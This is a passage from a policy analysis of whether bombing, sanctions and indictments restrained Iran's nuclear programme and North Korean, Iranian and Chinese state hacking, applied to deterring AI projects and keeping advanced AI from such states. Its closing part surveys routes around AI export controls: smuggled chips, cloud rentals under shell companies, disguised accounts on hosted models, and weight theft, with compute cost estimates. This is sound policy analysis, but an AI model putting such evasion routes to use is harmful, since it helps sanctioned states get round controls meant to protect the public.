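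By June 2025 the 60 per cent stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. Iran had stopped short of weapons-grade for four years, though it could have produced enough for a first bomb within a week or two. Those who believe that rulers fear for their survival can cite this restraint as evidence, since crossing that line was the act most likely to bring an attack, but Iran was attacked without having crossed it.

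### What bombing did to inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were to meet, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The strikes hit seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material. They destroyed one of the three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor (2025).

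Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) reports that much of the enriched uranium probably survived. As the attack began, Iran told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its material and equipment. In February 2026, satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium.

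IAEA inspectors left Iran in June 2025, and a law of 2 July suspended cooperation with the agency. Access then partly recovered. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the board that by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. Meanwhile the three European governments had used the snapback to restore UN sanctions, a step that Russia and China reject. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that on 20 November the board passed a resolution pressing Iran to account for its uranium, and that Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement.

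Grossi attended indirect American–Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026 to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, this time starting a general war, and Iran struck back across the region, including at data centres in the Gulf. Inspections stopped completely and have resumed only at Bushehr, which accounts for three of Iran's 22 declared facilities.

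In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The UK government (2026) says the board had put off this step several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged new sanctions unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

### Sixty days of relief

After a ceasefire on 8 April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June 2026 that again gave Iran something to lose. Under the terms summarised in Axios' *READ* (2026), Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the United States would lift its naval blockade and let Iran sell oil, and the two sides would have 60 days to negotiate the nuclear programme. A final deal would bring a $300 billion reconstruction plan. PBS News reported that Trump said "we go back to bombing" if Iran failed to comply.

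The memorandum postponed the limits on enrichment and stockpiles, which Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, criticises as a free pass. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, Trump had dropped his demand for a permanent end to enrichment and suggested a 15-year suspension, but Iran wanted a shorter one. He also seemed to want the diluted uranium sent abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it.

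Grossi expected inspections to resume, but fighting broke out again. The interim ceasefire arrangement collapsed in July, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026), and the 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal. The episode is a weak test of whether benefits restrain Iran, because it lasted only a few weeks, the oil waivers were temporary by design, and Iran had already seen an American president withdraw from a much more detailed agreement.

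Preliminary talks continued in December. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) reports that Qatar has proposed an interim deal in which the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian assets, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites. Vice President Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House on 3 December to agree on a common message to Tehran. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiation, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day a Revolutionary Guard naval commander promised to break the blockade.

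### The argument over leaving the NPT

Iranian politicians have for years talked about leaving the NPT. AGSI's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* discusses a book in which the former diplomat Hossein Mousavian recounts that Javad Zarif, then foreign minister, suggested in 2019 that Iran suspend its NPT commitments and negotiate directly with Trump. The threat was a bargaining move then and may still be one, but there is now also a security argument. Mohsen Rezaei, the national security chief, said in August 2026 that the war had shown the world that an atomic bomb is worth more than hundreds of F-35 fighters, and that membership of the treaty does nothing to prevent an American attack.

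Lawmakers submitted an NPT withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, have also called for a review of Iran's NPT membership. Xinhua reported that Rezaei told Al Jazeera Iran remained committed to the late supreme leader Ali Khamenei's decree against nuclear weapons, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future".

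Iran was still a member in early December. Staying in has few drawbacks for Iran while it admits inspectors only to Bushehr. Leaving would give the United States and Israel a reason to attack, and would probably embarrass Russia and China, which defend Iran at the IAEA as a member with rights.

According to the Associated Press, Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed under Trump's threats of attack. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the programme and insisted that the agency keep what it learns confidential. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, set a further condition, that the agency condemn the attacks. The four Western governments on the board answer that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out and that a state cannot suspend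 safeguards. They are right about the law, but Iran's fear of another attack is also reasonable, since the last two came during negotiations.

Iran would refuse to admit inspectors whether it was hiding its uranium or feared for the uranium's safety. In a comment published by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, Andrea Stricker suggested that Tehran wanted no witnesses while it tried to rebuild, which could bring more strikes.

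### Did force work?

Supporters of the strikes can point out that nearly 25 years after the disclosure of Natanz, Iran has no known bomb, whereas North Korea, whose nuclear sites nobody bombed, has dozens. In June 2025 Iran was adding to its 60 per cent stock faster than ever, and diplomacy had not stopped it. According to an Institute for Science and International Security assessment described in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the strikes disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. A year later Iran was discussing a suspension of enrichment, which it had refused until the attack. The concession was smaller than it would have been before the strikes, because Iran had few working centrifuges left.

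The opposing argument starts with Iran's response to each attack. Iran installed more centrifuges after Stuxnet, cut back inspections after the killing of Fakhrizadeh and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent after the blackout at Natanz. After the bombing, the agency could no longer monitor ten bombs' worth of uranium. An Iranian official could hardly miss that the United States attacked his country twice while it was in the NPT, had inspectors on its territory and was negotiating, whereas North Korea left the treaty and was safe. In the version of the condition that allows for punishment of the innocent, each attack during talks raises r, and threats lose their effect on a government that expects to be attacked anyway.

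The evidence for that reading is incomplete. Iran had been expanding its programme before several of these attacks, and nobody knows how far it would have gone without them. Speeches also do not show that its leaders have decided to build a weapon. The evidence that the attacks delayed the programme is much stronger than the evidence that they deterred Iran or made it more determined to build a weapon.

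Even the delay became hard to measure after June 2025. Enriching one bomb's worth of 60 per cent uranium to weapons-grade takes about 1 per cent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. By a standard calculation, some 175 of Iran's advanced centrifuges could do it in about a month, and they would fit in a small building or a tunnel. The Institute for Science and International Security names the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible site for rebuilding. Before the strikes, the agency could have said within days whether Iran had moved its 60 per cent stock. Estimates of Iran's breakout time now depend on guesses about uranium and centrifuges that no inspector has seen.

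### Iran as a model for MAIM

In September 2025, before the second round of bombing, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American preemption of Iran. They also argue that the risk of sabotage deters dangerous projects and pushes states towards inspection and enforceable agreements.

The first part of the comparison holds up, since the United States and Israel attacked when they judged the programme intolerable, without a precise red line. The claim about deterrence is weaker, because Iran knew it was a target from 2010 at the latest and still enlarged its stock of enriched uranium to almost fifty times what the deal had allowed. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that MAIM needs only to delay a programme by some years, which sabotage and bombing may have done. But the second round of bombing came eight months after the first. By the Iranian commander's count, shipping through Hormuz has fallen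 from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day. The attackers had also escalated from a computer worm to assassinations, then air strikes and finally a war, although MAIM's escalation ladder is supposed to keep such contests under control.

Pressure on Iran has had mixed effects on inspection. Iran accepted its most intrusive monitoring five years after Stuxnet, which fits the idea that pressure leads to verification. But the monitoring also came with sanctions relief and American acceptance of enrichment, and it stopped within a few years of the relief ending. Open bombing had a worse result. Just before the June 2025 attack, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it. The visit was cancelled because of the attack, and inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is. Any regime that combines inspection with a threat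 of bombing has this problem, since a list of sites for inspectors could also serve as a list of targets. This includes the MIRI draft treaty, which would require members to declare their clusters and permits strikes on violators.

MAIM is also supposed to be mutual, but Iran could not threaten an American nuclear programme in return. When China was close to its first bomb in 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites and decided against it. The Iranian case therefore offers a good deal of evidence about how Washington or Beijing might treat a weak state's AI projects, but little about how they would treat each other's.

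Bombing might delay an isolated state's AI project for longer than it delayed Iran's enrichment, because Iran can build replacement centrifuges, while neither Iran nor North Korea can make advanced AI chips. But a trained model is even easier to hide than uranium. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent weighs nearly half a tonne and needs special containers, whereas a model fits on a few hard drives, and a government can copy it before an attack.

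## Did threats and penalties change what their hackers do?

Both governments have used hackers against foreign targets for well over a decade, and would use them to steal an AI model. The targeted countries have responded with indictments, sanctions, seizures and occasionally sabotage. Judging whether these responses worked requires establishing who was behind each attack, which security specialists call attribution, and governments publish only some of what they know.

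### North Korea: from revenge to theft

In November 2014 hackers erased data on thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published the company's internal emails. Sony was about to release a comedy that ridiculed Kim Jong Un, and *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, describes the attack as revenge. After the hackers threatened cinemas, the large American chains dropped the film, and Sony released it online and in a few hundred smaller venues. The clean-up cost about $35 million that financial year. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month. In January 2015 President Obama imposed sanctions on ten officials and on three North Korean organisations that were already under American sanctions.

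The next large attack, in February 2016, was for money. Hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York orders to pay out $951 million belonging to Bangladesh's central bank. The Fed stopped most of the transfers, but $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of it disappeared through casinos. American prosecutors did not charge a North Korean until September 2018. Most of the punishment fell on intermediaries. The Philippine central bank fined the bank that had received the money, and a court convicted its branch manager.

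In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. England's health service cancelled some 19,000 appointments, while the attackers collected only about $140,000. Seven months later the White House publicly blamed North Korea. Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser, told reporters that the president had little room to apply more pressure because he had already used nearly every means short of starving North Korea's people. In September 2018 prosecutors charged a programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony hack, the Bangladesh Bank theft and WannaCry. North Korea says that he does not exist, and nobody has arrested him.

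By then the hackers were turning to cryptocurrency, digital money whose transactions appear on public ledgers. In February 2025 they took $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI named North Korea within five days and asked other companies to block the funds. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4 per cent of the money had been frozen. The US Treasury later cut off access to American banks for Huione, a Cambodian group it accused of laundering North Korean money.

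The largest theft came on or about 29 October 2026, when hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the biggest exchange by trading volume. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later (Radcliffe 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It also published the addresses that held the money and urged companies to block transactions from them (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance said it was covering the losses with its own funds. Five weeks after the theft, Trump was hinting at a summit with Kim.

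American investigators have become much faster at attributing thefts to North Korea. They took 31 months to charge anyone over the Bangladesh Bank theft and needed two days for the Binance theft. The chance of getting caught (p in the condition for complying with an agreement) has risen almost to one for these thefts. The thefts grew anyway, because getting caught does North Korea very little harm.

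### Penalties and yearly totals

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes estimates of how much North Korean hackers steal each year. The table lists these estimates next to the main American measures from the same year. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from The Record, and the 2025 figure comes from Asia Times, which republished Chainalysis's own analysis.

| Year | Stolen (US$ billion) | Main American measures |
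|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.52 | Charges and sanctions against Park Jin Hyok; sanctions on his employer |
| 2019 | 0.27 | Sanctions on three hacking groups |
| 2020 | 0.30 | Charges and sanctions against two Chinese men accused of laundering stolen funds |
| 2021 | 0.43 | Charges against two more North Korean hackers |
| 2022 | 1.7 | Sanctions on two services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency; seizure of $30 million |
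| 2023 | 0.66 | Sanctions on a third such service |
| 2024 | 1.34 | Charges against a hacker over ransom attacks on hospitals |
| 2025 | 2.02 | Huione cut off from American banks |

The rows add up to about $7.2 billion, but Chainalysis now puts the total for all years at no less than $6.75 billion, so it has evidently lowered some of its older estimates. It openly cut the 2023 figure from $1 billion to $660.5 million because other hackers had probably carried out some of the larger thefts, according to Security Boulevard's *North Korean Hackers Stole $1.34 Billion in Crypto in 2024* (2024). Estimates that can change by a third are good enough to show that thefts have risen since 2018, but not to show the effect of any single measure.

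The amount stolen fell by almost half after the first charges in 2018, and by more than half after the sanctions and seizure of 2022. Both falls could be evidence that the penalties worked, but one or two big thefts determine most years' totals. Without the Bybit theft, the 2025 total would have been about $0.5 billion, well below that of 2024. Chainalysis also counted 74 per cent fewer known attacks in 2025 than in 2024.

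The first half of 2026 shows that a drop in losses can be misleading. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), from a rival tracing company, attributes $643 million of thefts to North Korea, down from about $1.7 billion a year earlier. Two thefts in April accounted for $577 million of that. TRM did not think North Korea had slowed down, and attributed the drop to there being no theft as large as those of 2025. The Binance theft four months later was worth nearly ten times the half-year total.

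North Korea's share of all cryptocurrency theft is a steadier measure, since it does not rise just because cryptocurrency becomes more valuable. crypto.news' *North Korea-linked hackers drive 76% of 2026 crypto thefts* (2026) reports TRM's estimates that this share rose from 22 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2023, 39 per cent in 2024 and 64 per cent in 2025. The penalties may have had other effects, but they did not persuade North Korea to stop stealing cryptocurrency.

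There is one hint that income from elsewhere might reduce North Korean hacking more than threats and penalties do. Chainalysis found that North Korean thefts dropped by about 54 per cent after Kim met Vladimir Putin in June 2024, according to CoinChapter's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.34 Billion in Crypto in 2024*. Russia was by then paying for North Korean weapons, so Pyongyang may have needed stolen money less. But the Bybit theft came eight months after the summit, when the alliance with Russia was as close as ever.

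### How theft pays for weapons

Sanctions wiped out most of North Korea's export income, which helps to explain why stolen money is worth so much to Pyongyang. The hackers took $2.02 billion in 2025, more than four times the country's export earnings that year. The Binance theft alone was worth more than thirteen years of exports at the 2025 rate, and about a third of the whole economy in 2019, which OCCRP puts at an estimated $18 billion.

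These comparisons somewhat overstate what the thieves earn, because launderers take a cut and some money stays frozen or untouched for years. But a theft needs a small trained staff and someone to convert the proceeds, while coal exports need miners, ships and a buyer willing to break sanctions. Chainalysis finds that conversion usually takes about 45 days and depends heavily on Chinese-language laundering services. These services are the weak point in the business, but most are outside American reach.

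North Korea's weapons programme can pay its workers in local currency, but it needs foreign currency for imported parts, machine tools and fuel. American agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of funding for the programme. In 2024 a UN panel reported one government's estimate that hacking paid for about 40 per cent of the country's work on weapons of mass destruction. The panel did not name the government or show how that government reached the figure. There is almost certainly some link, though, because foreign currency from any source lets the state spend more of its other foreign currency on weapons.

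The penalties for the nuclear programme have increased the gain from theft, G, by closing off other ways of earning dollars. They did not start the thefts, since the Bangladesh Bank theft took place a month before the UN first restricted North Korean coal. But a government that could sell its coal and textiles freely would have less need to rob exchanges, and more to lose if its customers objected to the thefts.

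### The limits of hitting back

Obama promised a proportional response to the Sony attack. On 22 December 2014 North Korea lost its internet connection for about nine hours. Washington never said whether it was responsible, and few North Koreans can have noticed, because only a small vetted group can reach the global internet. The country has 1,024 IPv4 internet addresses, while a single large university may have more than 65,000.

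In January 2022 an American hacker whom North Korean spies had targeted repeatedly took the country's websites offline, working alone from home. The outages embarrassed the government at most, and none of the country's banks, hospitals or factories depended on its internet connection. Two months later North Korean hackers stole about $600 million from a video game's payment network.

More ambitious sabotage requires access to the target's systems. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme at about the time it attacked Iran's, but had failed because it could not reach the core machines. Many of North Korea's hackers work from China and other countries, so an attack on their computers would hit networks in those countries.

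The stolen money is more exposed, since anyone can follow it on a public ledger and an exchange can refuse to accept it. The United States seized $30 million in 2022, less than 2 per cent of the estimated amount stolen that year. Freezing stolen funds faster would reduce the thieves' income whether or not American threats deterred them. This form of denial is probably the most promising response to this kind of crime.

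Iran has more targets for retaliation than North Korea. After a failed attack on Israel's water system in April 2020, Israel reportedly knocked a major Iranian port offline, according to FDD's *The Dangers of Iran's Cyber Ambitions* (2022). In June 2025, hackers whom researchers link to Israel disrupted a state bank and destroyed about $90 million held at Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. But Iran can also disconnect itself from the internet. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* suggests that the national blackout that began on 28 February 2026 may have protected Iran from further intrusion. Staying offline would be very expensive for a trading country, whereas North Korea has this protection permanently.

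### Iran: attacks with a grievance

Iranian hackers have mostly tried to cause damage or gather intelligence. From 2011 to 2013 they flooded the websites of at least 46 American banks and financial companies with traffic. *Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour, 2018) cites the FBI's account that the attacks locked out hundreds of thousands of customers and cost tens of millions of dollars. An American intelligence document described them as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. The banks improved their defences, and the last round, in July 2013, had little visible effect. Prosecutors charged seven Iranians in March 2016, nearly three years later.

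In August 2012 the Shamoon attack destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. It came four months after a similar attack, reportedly by Israel, on Iran's own oil ministry. Anderson and Sadjadpour put the damage at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. No indictment followed. An updated Shamoon struck Saudi ministries and companies between November 2016 and January 2017.

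The next target was Sands, the Las Vegas casino company. Its owner, Sheldon Adelson, had suggested in October 2013 that the United States fire a nuclear weapon into the Iranian desert as a warning. Four months later, hackers erased data across the company's networks, at a reported cost of more than $40 million. A year after the attack, the director of national intelligence blamed Iran but announced no penalty.

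In July 2022 hackers shut down the Albanian government's websites and online services. Albania shelters members of an exiled Iranian opposition group. In September it expelled Iran's diplomats and became the first government known to have cut diplomatic relations over a cyber attack. Washington imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry, which it had already sanctioned in 2012. Within days, hackers attacked the computer systems of Albania's border police.

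The most damaging cyberattack inside the United States in years came during the 2026 war. On 11 March a group called Handala, widely regarded as a front for the Iranian state, deleted data at Stryker, a medical equipment company in Michigan. FDD (2026) reports that more than 200,000 devices were affected, while The Cipher Brief reports nearly 80,000 Windows devices. The company's ordering and shipping systems were down for nearly two weeks, and hospitals postponed surgeries because deliveries were late.

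After the April ceasefire, the Iranian hacking group Handala said its cyber war would go on but that it had "currently postponed overt confrontation" with the United States on orders from the "highest leadership", according to Threat Beat's *One Iran hacking group was told to pause overt attacks*. The group exaggerates, and other Iranian hackers carried on, but the statement suggests that Tehran can restrain at least some of its hackers when it has a reason.

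### Did the nuclear deal calm Iran's hackers?

Supporters of the 2015 nuclear deal often say that Iran's disruptive cyberattacks on the United States fell once serious talks began and rose again after Trump withdrew in 2018. The National Interest's *How Iran Could Wage a Cyber War Against America* (2020) makes both claims. Anderson and Sadjadpour, whose study came out before the withdrawal, support the first. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy under Obama, told Just Security in *Abandoning Iranian Nuclear Deal Could Lead to New Wave of Cyberattacks* that Iran had toned down its behaviour in several areas once it decided to negotiate.

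| Period | Iran's situation | Disruption in the United States | Disruption elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to July 2013 | Sabotage and tightening sanctions | Bank websites | Saudi Aramco; a Qatari gas company |
| November 2013 to July 2015 | Talks and partial relief | Sands | Israeli military networks, by Israel's account |
| July 2015 to May 2018 | Deal in force | None known to be the state's work | Saudi ministries and companies |
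| May 2018 to 2022 | American sanctions return | No major attack | Bahrain; Israel's water system (failed); Albania |
| 2023 to 2025 | War in Gaza; strikes on Iran in June 2025 | Several small water utilities | Mainly Israel |
| 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | Stryker and others | Targets across the Middle East |

The timing of the fall does not fit this account well. The attacks on banks petered out by July 2013, four months before the interim agreement, and the banks' better defences are enough to explain that. The attack on Sands came three months after the agreement, when Iran was already receiving relief. The quiet period came after July 2015, and it coincided with a new campaign in Saudi Arabia. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Just Security that the wars in Syria and Yemen had drawn Iran's hackers away from the West, and he did not credit the deal.

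Meyers may be right, but the move to Saudi targets does not rule out an effect from the deal. Western governments could take back the sanctions relief they had given Iran, whereas Saudi Arabia had given it nothing. A government trying to keep that relief would have behaved in much the same way.

The evidence for a rise after 2018 is weaker. CrowdStrike saw a "notable" change within 24 hours of Trump's announcement, but The Washington Times (2018) describes it as malicious emails to diplomats and telecommunications companies, which is spying. The Israeli think tank INSS (2024) attributes a renewed wave of attacks, including some that erased data at more than 200 companies, to American pressure. Yet FDD found no spectacular attack on the United States between 2018 and 2022 and called this puzzling.

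Supporters of the claim cite some incidents that are not evidence for it. The Iran Primer's *The Invisible U.S.-Iran Cyber War* lists a 2017 attack that nearly caused an explosion at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but the US Treasury later blamed that attack on a Russian research institute. It also lists the ransom attack that crippled Atlanta's city government in March 2018, two months before the American withdrawal. That attack was part of a criminal scheme that two Iranians had been running since about the start of the deal.

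Iran's hackers do not seem to simply retaliate when Iran is attacked. After the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, FDD (2025) records attacks on 51 American websites, which were trivial compared with Shamoon. The Belfer Center's *Rational Not Reactive* (2021) concludes that the cyber response experts expected never came, and that Iran gains more from worldwide spying than from a brief, embarrassing attack on the United States. Iran did fire ballistic missiles at an American base in Iraq, so it did retaliate by other means. Dawn reported that cyber defenders in the United States and Israel again saw little unusual activity after the two countries' strikes on Iran in June 2025.

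Iran probably held back from disrupting American targets while the deal lasted, though it is unclear how much the deal caused this. When the benefits ended, Iran's nuclear engineers resumed where they had left off, but its hackers did not. Disruption in the United States returned in November 2023, during the war in Gaza, when hackers tampered with Israeli-made equipment at several small water utilities. It became serious only when Iran and the United States were at war. The Belfer Center paper cautions that public data leave out attacks that defenders stopped early or kept quiet, and this limitation applies to the whole record.

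Iran's remaining trade does seem to restrain it in one respect. Unlike North Korea, which has no reputation as an economic partner to protect, Iran has not robbed banks and exchanges, even though it badly needs dollars and has far more hackers than it needs for spying on dissidents. FDD cites a Columbia University study which concluded that Iran was unlikely to attack global financial institutions for money because this would damage its credibility as an economic partner.

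### The bargain with China

China, which had far more to lose than North Korea or Iran, is the best-documented case of hackers changing course under threat. On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to set up a hotline and regular high-level talks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*. The understanding did not cover spying for national security.

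Just before Xi's state visit in 2015, Obama administration officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. China sold the United States about $480 billion of goods that year, and many of its largest companies needed American customers, suppliers or banks. The United States could therefore have threatened much more after these first sanctions. Washington never imposed them, so China could still avoid them by changing its behaviour.

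The American security company FireEye looked for a change in Chinese hacking in *Redline Drawn* (2016), using its records of 72 groups it suspected of working from China. It counted 262 successful intrusions from early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. By Lawfare's reading of the company's chart, active intrusions fell from 60 or 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than ten a month from the autumn of 2015.

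However, FireEye dates the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking. Xi was also centralising the armed forces' hacking units and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain, and security companies were publishing detailed accounts of Chinese operations. FireEye attributes the fall to all of these, along with American pressure. *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, published by The Cipher Brief, reports that the number of active operations had already halved by early 2015. The understanding therefore seems to have confirmed, and perhaps deepened, a change already under way.

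The theft also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including semiconductor manufacturers. Some hackers may have shifted to Russian targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* notes that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, saw Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly triple in the first seven months of 2016.

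The lull lasted about two years. By November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official was accusing China of breaking the understanding, and the next month American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies. Washington had by then started a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping its word. China's restraint, like Iran's on enrichment, lasted no longer than its good relations with Washington.

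American prosecutors filed criminal charges against Chinese officers in 2014 and against Park Jin Hyok in 2018, but none of them ever stood trial. The charges raised the prospect of sanctions on major Chinese companies, but they threatened North Korea with nothing worse than it already faced, as Bossert had admitted in 2017. China also needed the money less. It gave up one of many kinds of theft for a time, while North Korea would have to give up what may be its largest source of foreign currency.

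### Has a higher threshold held?

Defenders of deterrence can reply that the right test is mass-casualty attacks, not theft and vandalism. Neither North Korea nor Iran has caused mass casualties by hacking, although both have bitter enemies and hackers inside foreign networks. Both governments know that such an attack on the United States could bring a military response, a threat that a ruler who fears for his life takes seriously. Their behaviour over a decade is consistent with this, since they have hit companies, embarrassed governments and stolen money without provoking their victims to go to war.

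North Korea's record offers some support for the idea that threats and penalties restrain its hackers. After the Sony attack, they threatened cinemas with violence that never came. In December 2014, South Korea's nuclear power operator received stolen designs and threats to destroy its reactors. Seoul blamed the North, but nothing happened to the reactors. Kim Jong Un had called cyber warfare an "all-purpose sword" the year before, so moral objections probably do not explain the restraint. The hackers may have held back out of fear, or they may have had no means of carrying out the threat.

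Lack of ability is a more natural explanation than deterrence for why Iranian hackers have not caused mass casualties. Anderson and Sadjadpour call Iran a third-tier cyber power that faces a "ceiling of capability", with little sign of improvement over its first decade of cyber operations. FDD's study cites the industrial security company Dragos, which found that Iranian groups probing American utilities lacked the specialised tools to damage them. Nobody else has yet killed large numbers of people by hacking either, including Russia, which has had far better hackers and has fought a full-scale war in Ukraine.

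Failed attempts are better evidence about deterrence than an absence of successful attacks, because a government that tries and fails was not deterred. The best example is the April 2020 attack on Israel's drinking water, which FDD thinks could have caused a public health crisis. Israel has nuclear weapons and regularly strikes Iranian targets. If Tehran ordered the attack to cause such a crisis, the risk of retaliation did not deter it. But the hackers may have meant only to show that they could get in, and no public evidence establishes what they intended.

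The 2026 war is a stronger test because Iran was already under heavy bombing and had less reason than ever to fear retaliation. In late March Handala threatened American water utilities, and on 29 and 30 March Iranian drones struck a power and desalination plant in Kuwait, according to FDD. Since Iran was willing to bomb a plant that supplies drinking water, it does not seem to have ruled out attacking one by computer. Yet CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* judges that the wartime intrusions into American infrastructure were probably not especially sophisticated, and that they exploited basic weaknesses. Tehran may still have been more cautious about attacking the American mainland than Kuwait, since killing civilians in Ohio could have brought a harsher war, but the simpler explanation is that its hackers did about as much as they could.

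If fear keeps the two states below the threshold, it should continue to do so as their hackers improve. If they lack the skill to cross it, their restraint will last only until they gain that skill through training, a foreign partner or AI tools. The evidence favours lack of skill for Iran and is inconclusive for North Korea. Stealing an AI company's model would fall below the threshold in any case. It would kill nobody, and the thieves could expect the same response as after the Bangladesh Bank and Bybit thefts, which was a public accusation, an indictment that no court could enforce and sanctions on people already under sanctions.

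## Can advanced AI be kept out of their reach?

Threats and penalties would probably not stop either government from stealing an AI model, so other countries have to rely on preventing the theft. In the compliance condition, this means keeping q, the chance of success, close to zero. A government that cannot make its own AI chips has five ways to get advanced AI, and outsiders can close some of them much more easily than others.

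| Route | What it yields | What stands in the way | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or smuggling chips | Hardware for training models and running them in private | Embargoes, few manufacturers, the visibility of large clusters | Small numbers of ordinary graphics cards; no large cluster |
| Renting cloud computing under false names | Training capacity by the hour | Customer checks, which are weakest for small orders | None for training a large model |
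| Using hosted models through disguised accounts | The best models on public sale, with refusals and monitoring | Country blocks and account bans | Extensive for both states |
| Downloading open-weight models | Models some months behind the best, with no monitoring | Only the need for chips to run them | Direct evidence from both countries |
| Stealing model weights | The latest model, including any the company has not released | The company's own security | None |

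### Buying, smuggling and renting chips

The United States prohibits sales of advanced AI chips to both countries. A UN resolution of December 2017 also forbids all member states to sell North Korea machinery or electrical equipment, including ordinary computers. Small quantities get through anyway. In 2025 South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a state think tank, reported that North Korean papers on subjects such as facial recognition listed an Nvidia graphics card among their equipment. Iranian drones that Ukraine shot down in 2022 contained many American electronic parts.

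Either government could afford far more chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the 20,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in two months would cost about $625 million, a tenth of the $6.3 billion that hackers took from Binance in October 2026. With cooling, they would draw roughly 28 megawatts, about 1 per cent of North Korea's electricity output by South Korean estimates. The harder problems are finding someone who will sell that many and hiding them afterwards. If Scher and colleagues are right that smugglers have brought at least 100,000 H100s into China, a large stock of untracked chips lies across North Korea's main border. A broker could probably divert sixteen of them unnoticed, but 20,000 would be up to a fifth of that stock, and they would then have to run together in a country that several intelligence agencies watch by satellite.

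A state can train a model on rented chips and download the result, so it needs no data center of its own that others could find or bomb. A training run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 hours on an H100 chip, which would cost $700,000 at $2.50 an hour, a plausible price in 2025. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million.

The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Even with such a rule, a shell company that rents a few dozen chips would look much like any start-up. An order for 20,000 chips over two months would attract more questions, because few cloud companies have that many to spare and those that do usually know their largest customers. There is no public evidence that North Korea or Iran has trained a large model on rented chips, but North Korean hackers are used to opening accounts under invented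 names. *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, by the South Korean security company Genians, examined thirteen malicious files that the North Korean spying group Kimsuky was circulating in August 2026. The files depended on eight separate accounts at the code-sharing site GitHub.

### What sixteen chips can do

The MIRI draft treaty lets members keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring, and a non-party could hide that many in an office. Each chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. If the developer gets half of that in practice, the cluster performs

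16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

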